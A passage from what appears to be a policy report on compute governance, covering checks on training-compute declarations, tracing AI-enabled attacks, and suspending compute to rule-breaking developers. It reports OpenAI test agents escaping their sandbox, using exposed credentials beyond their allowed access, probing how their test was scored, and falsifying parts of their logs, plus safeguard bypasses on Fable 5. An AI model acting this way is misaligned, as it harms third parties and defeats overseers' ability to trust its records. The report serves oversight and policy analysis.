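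The developer is telling the truth in the second and third rows and understating its compute in the other two. The 8-bit case exceeds the threshold even at low utilisation because the chip's peak speed is twice as high and the European Commission counts operations in every number format equally.

Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training between 20 and 60 per cent. Across that range, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in the 16-bit format takes between 4.7 million and 14 million H100-hours. A customer that used fewer than 4.7 million hours is probably below the 10^25 threshold, unless it trained in 8-bit or built on another company's model. A customer that used more than 14 million is above it, unless some of the hours went into work that doesn't count towards the threshold. Between those two figures, billing records can give a government reason to question the developer,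 but they can't show whether it crossed the threshold.

Averaging the estimates wouldn't resolve the case either. Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean of the hardware and design estimates, a type of average that leans towards the lower number. If the developer's design estimate is 8 × 10^24 and the authority's hardware estimate is 1.28 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The ordinary average is 1.04 × 10^25, just above it. A developer's legal duties shouldn't depend on which average the regulator prefers, especially when one of the two estimates may be false.

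### Evidence that could settle the question

If the developer claims that its chips ran slowly, the authority could check the claim against the provider's machine data. Counters on the chips can distinguish 25 per cent utilisation from 40 per cent, but they also count calculations that the developer repeated to save memory, and the Commission excludes those calculations. Repeating the whole first pass through the model raises the work per token from six operations per parameter to eight. A run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would then register as 1.07 × 10^25, so an honest developer could appear to have crossed the threshold. The authority would have to ask how much the developer repeated and check the answer against the training code.

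If the claim about experiments is true and the developer spent 62 days training the model on all 3,750 chips and 38 days on experiments, the training should appear as one job across the whole cluster. The experiments would more likely appear as many smaller jobs. Heim and colleagues note that traffic between machines indicates which ones are working on the same job, so a provider could check for this pattern without reading any code.

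The pattern of compute use in the provider's records wouldn't show whether an experiment contributed to the finished model. The authority would need the developer's run logs to determine this, because they record when each job started, which saved version of the model it started from, and what it produced. If the final model was trained from parameters saved during a run the developer called an experiment, that run was part of the model's training.

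Run logs also record how many tokens the model processed, which allows a check that doesn't depend on utilisation. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. A total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would mean it trained on about 13 trillion tokens, while 1.28 × 10^25 would mean about 21 trillion. An inspector can count the parameters in the finished model. The token count is harder to verify because the model file needn't contain it, so the inspector would have to compare the logs with the dataset's size and the run's speed.

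Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could expose a developer that had reported a tenth of the true figure. The method would help little in the present case, because better training data could easily explain the advantage a model would get from 60 per cent more compute.

An independent auditor could examine the logs, the machine data and the model together, and interview the engineers. Employees are also a source of evidence, because several people at the developer will know how large the run was. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Someone planning to falsify a declaration has to consider that a colleague might report it and that the provider's records would support the colleague.

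A developer that uses its own data centre has no rental bill, but an authority could check its electricity bill instead. If each H100 and its share of the servers and cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, 9 million chip-hours use about 12.6 gigawatt-hours. The electricity bill could confirm roughly how long the chips ran, but it would show much less about their utilisation and could include electricity used for other work in the building. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, so an authority could compare that figure with the bill.

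### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, €15 million is about what it paid for the chips.

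These powers apply to the "provider of the general-purpose AI model", which in the AI Act means the developer. The European Commission's *Article 91*, an official page on information requests, says each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. The article gives the Commission no equivalent power over the company that rented out the chips. Erben and colleagues found the legal authority for obtaining cloud records unclear. They noted that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's cooperation even if it had the authority.

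For now, the Commission's best option is probably to ask the developer for its rental invoices. This is weaker than hearing from each compute provider directly, because the developer could leave out a supplier. Still, concealing or forging invoices is much more serious than choosing a convenient utilisation figure, and an employee or supplier could expose it.

Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their compute providers for usage data as proof of compliance. An honest company just below the threshold might welcome this as an easy way to end an inquiry, but a dishonest one would decline or offer records from only some of its providers. The Commission could at least use a refusal to decide where to look more closely.

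If a developer's answers are insufficient, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, a law firm's copy of the article. For these evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to source code, the model's parameters and the machines that host it, including any access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

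With that access, an expert could count the model's parameters and test its abilities. But the machines that host a model may not be the ones that trained it, and a developer may have returned its rented training chips months earlier. The Commission would therefore need records kept by the developer or the compute provider to reconstruct the training run. A rule on customer records should require companies to keep machine data long enough for a later investigation, at least for customers near the threshold.

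### Matching records without exposing trade secrets

Chip-hours reveal how much a developer spends on research, and utilisation reveals how good its engineers are at running large clusters. Parameter and token counts reveal part of how the model was built. Erben and colleagues consider hardware information generally less sensitive than information about the model's design and data, which is one reason they prefer hardware-based estimates for regulation.

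An authority could limit what it collects by asking for the least sensitive information first. Chip-hours would be enough to exclude most customers from further checks. The authority would request utilisation only for customers whose chip-hours were inconclusive, and details of the model only if doubt remained. It could also use averages for the whole cluster instead of a log from every chip. Erben and colleagues suggest this because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which makes individual logs unwieldy.

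The developer and the compute provider should send their reports separately to the authority. Some of the largest compute providers also develop AI models, so a developer that asked its provider to confirm its declaration could reveal its training plans to a competitor. Alternatively, an independent auditor could receive both reports and tell the authority only whether the total exceeded the threshold. Auditors could be subject to rules like those the European Commission already has for the experts it appoints to evaluate models. The Commission considers any shared ownership with AI companies and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months, and it requires the experts to protect confidential information.

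Each week, a developer could send the authority a cryptographic hash of its run logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the logs. The developer would keep the logs themselves, but if a dispute arose a year later, it would have to produce logs that matched the hashes. This would expose any changes the developer made after it sent the hashes, but not false information it recorded from the start.

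Sealed areas in newer chips might eventually certify how much compute a job used. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found less work on this than on using these areas to audit finished models. Until such methods are ready for commercial use, confidentiality will depend mainly on how well the authority and its auditors protect the records.

Confidentiality also has a legal limit, because a developer facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it. Under the European Commission's procedure, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full documents but can't show them to the developer. A company that volunteers documents for such a case accepts that those lawyers and experts may read them. Compute providers would need to know this before agreeing to a voluntary scheme, since the records could reveal how they run their data centres as well as what the customer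 did.

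## Tracing a harmful model or attack back to its maker

In tracing, an investigator starts with a harm, such as a break-in at a hospital, and tries to find out who was behind it, whereas export screening, early notice and compute checks start with a customer and examine what it is doing. For a full trace, the investigator has to work back from the harm to the system that caused it, then to the AI model in that system, the job that trained or altered the model, the account that rented chips for the job, and finally a person.

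| Step | Evidence that could establish it | What a compute provider's customer records add |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to system | The victim's logs, internet addresses, files the attacker left behind | Nothing, until an address leads to a provider |
| System to model | Files on a seized server, or the logs of a company that hosts the model | At most, that the customer had chips able to run a model |
| Model to training job | Comparison with known models, the developer's run logs | A short list of customers for a very large job, almost nothing for a small one |
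| Job to account | Billing and machine data | The account, if the provider kept the data |
| Account to person | Identity and ownership checks, payments, log-in addresses | Most of the evidence |

### The operator, the alterer and the developer

Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, breaks into a hospital's computers from a rented server in Ohio. The server runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. Before the attack, somebody fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small amount of data) so it would no longer refuse to help with hacking. Investigators might be looking for the operator who launched the agent, the person who altered the model, or the company that first trained it, and these could easily be in three different countries and have no connection to one another.

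Customer records are most useful for finding the operator, because the investigators don't need to examine the model. The hospital's logs contain the server's internet address, and the provider that owns the address can look up which account was using it at the time. If the agent had called a model hosted elsewhere, there would be another account to look up at the company hosting the model.

Finding out who altered the model is much harder. An expert with a copy of the file could probably work out which published model it came from, since fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly. But the file needn't contain any trace of the account that paid for the work, and the job would have been tiny. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 30 H100-hours,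 or $60 at $2 an hour. Sixteen chips could finish it in two hours. A large provider will have had a great many jobs like it that month, and it normally can't look inside any of them. Its records could confirm that a suspect rented chips in the right week, but investigators would have to get the suspect's name from somewhere else, such as the account that uploaded the altered model to a public website.

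The company that first trained the model would be easier to find from customer records, because so few customers rent enough chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP that the list of candidates would be short. But companies that publish large models usually put their names on them, so the list would matter mainly when the model was secret or stolen.

So the two people investigators are most likely to need help finding are small customers. The fine-tuning job above used less than a two-millionth of 10^26 FLOP, and an attacker who calls a hosted model may not need to rent an AI chip at all. A duty to identify customers only above a compute threshold, or above the export rule's 12 million TPP, would leave no record of either person. To trace them, governments would need a rule that covers every account, including the cheapest.

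### What the 2024 proposal would have recorded

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its January 2024 proposal, which it has never finalised, for this kind of investigation. The proposal's identification rules have no minimum size. They cover free trials as well as paid accounts, and they extend to proxy services, which pass on a customer's internet traffic under a different address. BIS estimated that between 25 and 1,837 American companies would have to comply. The higher figure assumes that every telecoms reseller also resells cloud computing, which is surely an overestimate, but the wide range shows how little the government knew about who was in the business.

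Providers would collect the following from every prospective customer:

- name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account

BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome and wasn't needed to verify someone's identity. If the customer is a company, the provider would also collect the required details for each beneficial owner.

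Providers would have to verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Each provider would write its own procedure, using documents, other evidence or both, as long as it produced a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. The procedure would have to state when the provider would refuse an account, how long a customer could use one while checks continued, and how an honest customer who failed the checks could get the result corrected. BIS asked for comments on whether to let customers in before verification was complete. For tracing, providers should not do so, at least for accounts that can send traffic to the internet, because an attack may take only a weekend.

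If only foreigners are verified, a hacker abroad can avoid the identity check by claiming to be American, as long as their payment details and internet address don't contradict the claim. BIS evidently saw this problem, since it asked whether the required data would be enough to tell foreign customers from domestic ones. Verifying everyone would solve it, but would also create files on millions of Americans who have done nothing wrong, which is the main civil-liberties objection to broad data retention.

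Providers would keep the identity records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. That is probably long enough for most attacks, because victims tend to notice them and the attacker's account will be recent. It is less suited to finding whoever altered a model. If someone fine-tuned a model in January 2027 and closed the account in February, the provider could delete the records in February 2029, but the model might still be in use years later.

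The minimum record also describes the customer and how the provider checked the customer's identity. It doesn't include what the machines were doing or which server address the customer held at a given hour, and an investigator needs that address history to trace an attack to an account. BIS mentioned better logging only as one of the good practices that might earn a provider an exemption. A tracing rule should require providers to record address history and keep it for as long as they keep the identity records.

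A provider could apply to be exempted from identifying customers if it had a sound programme for deterring abuse. This exemption makes sense for preventing attacks but little sense for tracing them, because when an attacker gets past the provider's defences, nobody has the attacker's name. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, and they were right as far as tracing is concerned.

### Resellers and special measures

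The proposal would let American providers deal only with foreign resellers that ran identification programmes to the same standard as their own, so that investigators could still trace customers who bought through a reseller. If BIS asked for a copy of a reseller's programme, the provider would have ten days to produce it. If a provider had evidence that a reseller had no working programme, or that customers were using the reseller's accounts for attacks, it would have to report any malicious activity, close the accounts involved and end the relationship within 30 days. Each year, providers would also certify that their own programmes were up to date and tell BIS how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and what they had done about it.

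Cloud providers, like chip suppliers under the export rule, would have influence over their customers but little desire to find evidence that would lose them a sale.

BIS could go further with two "special measures". One would prohibit or restrict accounts for a foreign person or company with a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks, or of reselling them to people who did. The other would do the same for foreign customers across a country from which many attacks came. Before using either, the Commerce Secretary would have to investigate, consult other departments including State, Defense and Justice, and weigh the harm to legitimate business. For a country, the Secretary would also consider whether it had a legal assistance treaty with the United States and how successful American investigators had been in getting information there. This would give a government that wanted to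 protect its cloud customers a reason to answer American requests for information promptly.

The measures would take effect 30 days after publication. This is far too slow to stop a hacker who changes servers every few days, but the measures could work against a reseller with an office, staff and regular customers. Commenters warned that foreign customers would move to non-American providers. The country-wide measure makes this more likely because it would punish companies for what others in their country did.

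### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

An attack in July 2026 shows how an investigation can succeed with almost no help from customer identification. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know which model the attacker had used. It thought the model was either a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one without safeguards.

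Both guesses were wrong. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises, and they had escaped from their test environment. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's technical report, and some came from its GPT-5.6 Sol model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had itself trained the models, altered them and run the agents.

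Hugging Face had plenty of evidence about what the agents did, but none of it showed who was responsible. The company's later timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them partly from its own platform's logs and partly from logs that it recovered from the agents' launchpad, a machine rented by an uninvolved customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The safety filters on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would normally have taken days.

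The answer came from OpenAI, by accident. The technical report gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it, source unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside company, and contacts Hugging Face |
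| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

On 20 July, OpenAI was only trying to get the stolen credentials cancelled when Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI learned that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's evidence supported the match, since it contained the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account where OpenAI had found the credentials. Hugging Face either hadn't yet found the server name when it made its announcement on 16 July or hadn't recognised its significance.

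Infrastructure records were therefore essential, but they covered machines, files and credentials. Customer identity records played no reported part, and some would have been misleading. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first statement that its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four outside services, using one as a relay and another to store data. A provider asked to identify the customer behind either of those two accounts would have named someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

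Identification might still have helped show who had connected to the relay. If the relay's connection logs contained an address from OpenAI's network, whoever supplied that address could have named OpenAI. But someone would have had to get the logs from one company and the name from another, and the agents had also sent requests through various public web services. It is hard to say whether this would have taken less than the week between the end of the intrusion and the discovery of its source.

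A week is also close to the best case. OpenAI kept thorough logs, noticed something wrong and contacted the victim voluntarily, none of which a criminal gang would have done. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which presumably made it easier for the companies to cooperate.

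The account of how they found the connection comes from the companies themselves. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages between the agents and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, the agents had falsified some part of the record, though always on a small scale. If an AI system can alter the log of what it did, investigators have good reason to want a second log from a company whose records the system can't reach.

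The transcripts also helped explain why the agents broke in, which the victim's evidence could not. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they had come to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Hugging Face later softened its claim about the answers, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Motive can decide whether a break-in is a crime or an accident, and only the developer had the record of the agents' reasoning.

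### Anthropic's espionage case

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group of spies had used its AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says the company detected the operation in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker*, Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

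Anthropic could start from its own customers in this case, because the attackers were using Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on its service. It could connect their requests to the model with the accounts they used, without waiting for a victim to find an internet address in a log. The model's developer was also already known.

A cloud provider could have added very little, because if Claude was running on rented chips, the provider's records would have shown only that the customer was Anthropic. The 2024 proposal probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to identify the attackers either, because it covers only infrastructure as a service, not the sale of access to a finished model. Any attacker who uses a hosted model has an account with the company that hosts it, so a tracing rule that covered only rented machines would miss some of the best evidence.

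Anthropic now does this kind of work on a much larger scale. A catalogue of security research indexes Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 under 37 groups. But a label such as GTG-1002 identifies a group rather than a person, and investigators can tie a group to a government without knowing which individuals were involved. Outsiders also depend on Anthropic's judgement, since it holds the account data. Before imposing a sanction or prosecuting anyone, a government would want to see that data itself and compare it with payment records, log-in addresses and its own intelligence.

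### Stolen names

The commenters who told BIS in 2021 that capable hackers would evade identity checks had a serious point. An attacker can open an account with somebody else's documents, which good verification makes harder, or take over an honest customer's existing account, which verification doesn't prevent at all. OpenAI's agents did the latter without anyone telling them to, and a human attacker can buy stolen log-in details cheaply.

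Records of a hijacked account are still useful. Investigators can quickly reach the real owner, who will usually want to help and can shut the attacker out. Login records may show a sudden change from the owner's office to a server abroad, which gives investigators another address to trace and is evidence that the owner wasn't involved. But that address may belong to another hijacked machine, and each extra step takes time and may require another country's permission. Customer identification will lead investigators to careless criminals far more often than to foreign intelligence services.

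Identifying the wrong customer can also do damage. Schneier thought there would have been an international crisis if the model that attacked Hugging Face had been Chinese. If OpenAI's agents had used a Chinese company's exposed credentials, the best available customer record would have pointed to China for a week. A government should use an account holder's name to start an investigation, but it needs evidence from at least one independent source, such as the machine where the attack originated, before accusing anyone in public.

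### Copied models and foreign hosts

Open-weight models pose a different problem. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the intrusion, and an attacker could have downloaded the same model to carry one out. Tracing the attacker's model to its maker would lead to Z.ai, which would not have known about the attack. If someone had fine-tuned the model on a few chips of their own, there would be no customer record of the fine-tuning. Customer records would still help if the attacker rented machines to run the model, but they would lead to the operator rather than the maker. Governments that want to trace altered models would probably learn more from the websites that distribute them, because each upload is tied to an account and a date.

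Foreign hosts are harder to deal with because an American rule can't make a company in another country identify the customers of machines it owns. The rule can reach American providers and, through them, their foreign resellers. The special measures wouldn't help, because they restrict access to American cloud services and such a company might not use any.

Driving attackers away from American providers would still have some value. A hospital can't easily block all traffic from a large American cloud, since many of the services it relies on run there, but it may lose nothing by blocking an obscure host known for attacks. The benefit would shrink if honest foreign customers left too, because the obscure hosts would then carry more legitimate traffic and be harder to block. American investigators would still have to ask the police in a host's country to find out who rented a server, and the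 host might not have recorded a name.

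## Withholding compute from developers who breach licences or safety duties

A regulator that catches a developer breaking a safety rule can fine it, but the developer can keep training while it contests the fine. If the developer rents its chips, the regulator could instead have the compute provider stop supplying them. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse a developer that lacks a required licence, refuse to run a model that breaks the rules, or switch off an AI system that is spreading like a computer worm. They compare providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and turn some of them away.

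A government could give compute providers a list of suspended developers to turn away, much as it gives airlines a no-fly list. Providers would only have to match names, and the government would be responsible for who was on the list. A law could also require providers to judge for themselves whether a customer has met its safety duties, which is much harder and is the source of most objections to using providers as enforcers.

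### From breach to restoration

Suppose a law requires a licence to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. (Neither the United States nor the EU has such a licence.) A licensed developer rents 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and on day 50 the regulator learns that it has left out a security measure its licence requires. The case would run differently depending on who makes the decisions:

| Step | Provider obeys a named order | Provider judges compliance itself |
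|---|---|---|
| Register or order | Regulator names the developer, the breach and the jobs that must stop | Provider works out what the law requires and whether the customer has done it |
| Check before supplying large capacity | Provider looks up the customer and its owners on a list | Provider asks for safety documents and assesses them |
| Notice | Regulator sends its reasons and a date | Provider sends a warning under the contract |
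| Suspension | Provider stops what the order lists | Provider chooses how much to stop |
| Appeal | Developer challenges the regulator before a tribunal or court | Developer complains to the provider or sues for breach of contract |
| Restoration | Regulator lifts the order | Provider decides when it is satisfied |

The regulator could publish a list of licensed developers, a list of suspended ones, or both. If it published only the list of suspended developers, a company on it could set up a subsidiary and rent again, unless the provider checked who owned the subsidiary. A list of licensed developers makes this harder because the new subsidiary wouldn't be on it. However, most customers that rent thousands of chips don't need a licence, since they aren't training a model large enough to require one. The provider would therefore have to ask each large customer what the chips are for, and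 the subsidiary could lie.

Giving notice of a suspension lets the developer correct a mistake before it does any damage, but it also gives the developer time to copy its half-trained model to another provider and continue training there. The regulator could reduce this risk by sending the order to every large provider at once. For emergencies, the law could allow suspension without notice if the developer gets a hearing within a few days.

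The order should also distinguish training from running finished models. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can resume after a pause with little lost work. The main cost of a pause is idle chips, which for 29,000 H100s comes to about $1.4 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Stopping the machines that run a finished model would cut off its users, who may have had no part in the breach. Since a provider can't always tell which machines are training and which are serving users, the regulator could first order the developer to stop the training run. The provider would then use its machine data to check whether a large job had ended, and would cut the developer's capacity only if it hadn't.

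A developer that wins its appeal may still not get its compute back. A provider losing $1.4 million a day on idle chips may rent them to someone else, and the developer may be unable to find another 29,000 for months. The law would have to settle who pays for the idle chips and how long the provider must hold them.

### California's computing-cluster duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the closest any American legislature has come to such a system. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", defined as machines linked by a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost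 more than $100 million to train.

The operator's written procedures had to provide for the following:

- asking for the customer's identity, its business purpose, its means and source of payment, and an email address and telephone number
- assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- validating the customer's details and repeating the assessment before each further use on that scale
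- keeping the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the machines, with the date and time of each access
- keeping records of all this for seven years and giving them to the state's attorney general on request
- being able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or run models

A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version called these "know your customer" requirements. Unlike the federal proposal of January 2024, they covered American as well as foreign customers, and operators had to keep the records for seven years instead of two. But the section didn't require operators to find out who owned the customer. It also let them require a company to give corporate contact details instead of a named person's, which would have protected employees' privacy but made shell companies harder to detect.

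The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down but didn't say when to do so. It created no licence and didn't forbid operators from serving a developer that had broken its safety duties. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and the most likely use of the shutdown ability was to carry out a court's order. It is less clear whether a court could have given that order to an operator that had done nothing wrong.

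Operators also had to be able to shut down any model under the customer's control, including small models that the rest of the bill didn't cover. Developers needed their own ability to shut down models, and had to consider whether using it might disrupt critical infrastructure such as hospitals or power grids. The section on operators had no such requirement, although an operator would know less than the developer about who depended on the models.

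The bill's coverage also had gaps. It used the same speed test as President Biden's 2023 order, and a stand-alone site with 29,000 H100s would have been too slow to meet it. The site's operator would have had no duties, even though the site could train a covered model. The bill also didn't say over what period a customer's compute had to be "sufficient". A customer with 2,900 H100s would take nearly three years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

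The fines on operators were tiny for a business of this size. A first violation would have cost up to $50,000, which is less than an hour's rent for 29,000 chips. Later violations would have cost up to $100,000 each, capped at $10 million in total for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have owed 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, 10 per cent would have been about $14 million.

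Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that it regulated models by size instead of by how risky their use was, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings and burden large ones in harmless settings. That is a fair objection to using compute to decide which models are dangerous, but it is weaker against the bill's section on computing clusters, because a regulator can withhold compute only from developers that need a lot of it.

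### Penalties on the developer

SB 53, the law that Newsom signed a year later, places no duties on cluster operators. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 also left out the annual independent audits that SB 1047 would have required from 2026. The auditors would have had to list every breach they found, and the attorney general could have read their full reports. Without these audits, the state relies more on developers' own reports and on employees who come forward, so it would probably find few breaches serious enough to justify a suspension.

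The EU's fines on developers are much larger, and it can also order a model off the market. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. Developers therefore already have most of the protections that a fair suspension procedure would give them. But withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't stop the developer from training its successor in Texas, and the AI Act gives compute providers no role in preventing that training.

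The federal government has no formal licence for developers either. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model.

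Several observers nonetheless think the United States now licenses models in practice. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote this in late June, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, used the same label in October on the legal site Lawfare, after the White House finished the framework but kept its text secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, called the order voluntary in form but said it created a substantial system for reviewing models. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argued that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

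However, the order sets no penalty for developers that refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, said that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong (quoted in Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*).

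The "de facto" label fits the pressure on a large American developer, which needs the government's goodwill in many other matters. But compute providers couldn't enforce the system, because there is no public list of approved models and they can't tell from a customer's chip-hours whether a model would meet the threshold of a classified hacking test. The test also can't be run until there is a model to examine, so much of a model's training will usually be over by the time the NSA decides that it is covered. A licence that compute providers could check would need a published trigger that developers can predict before training starts, and the amount of compute used is still the most practical one.

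### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government abruptly ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models it had just released, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it received the directive, which cited national security, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The directive covered all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

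The Commerce Department used export controls rather than the power in Executive Order 14409, and it acted against a developer's models instead of its chips. The case is therefore indirect evidence about withholding compute, but the best recent evidence of how a cut-off affects users and how much due process a government gives when it acts in a hurry.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to find software vulnerabilities. Once, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Anthropic said weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Commerce lifted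 the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The cut-off led to a fix in under three weeks, far faster than a fine would have. Whether the fix was worth a worldwide shutdown depends largely on whether Anthropic is right that the flaw gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government has published no evidence for judging the claim.

The process involved much less procedure than the one in the table. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials may have given an informal warning, since David Sacks, a White House adviser, said they had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and he had declined. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports this account and notes that Anthropic disputed the need for the order, calling it a misunderstanding.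 National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes tests for the government's review of new models, and these tests would suit a compute suspension equally well. Developers should be able to predict which models the rules cover. A review should have a time limit, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. A developer should get written reasons and a way to appeal to another authority, and the public should learn promptly of any restriction. The June directive met none of these tests in public.

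If the restriction ends automatically on a set date, a dangerous developer could get its chips back simply because the regulator lacked the staff to finish the case. Letting the regulator ask a court for more time would deal with this, and would also force it to explain the delay.

American customers lost both models although the directive wasn't aimed at them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so the only safe way to obey a narrow order was to apply it to everyone. A regulator could easily make the same mistake with compute. If it ordered a provider to stop a developer's training run and the provider couldn't tell training from other work, the provider might switch off all the developer's machines. In June, Anthropic's customers could still use its older models. If its cloud providers had cut off its access to chips, customers might have lost those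 models too.

According to De Mooy, universities, health systems and banks that build on frontier models learned that a government decision could switch off a critical supplier without warning. National Law Review reports that President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that such an off switch would damage American AI companies and the economies that build on their models.

Even Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but that it should use a process set out in statute, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI, after agreeing to limit GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at first, similarly cautioned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

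The US Constitution may also limit when the government can withhold compute. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech but argues that any licensing of them should include free-speech protections. Cutting off a developer's chips because it plans to publish a model is much closer to censorship than pausing a training run because of poor security.

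### How much leverage a provider has

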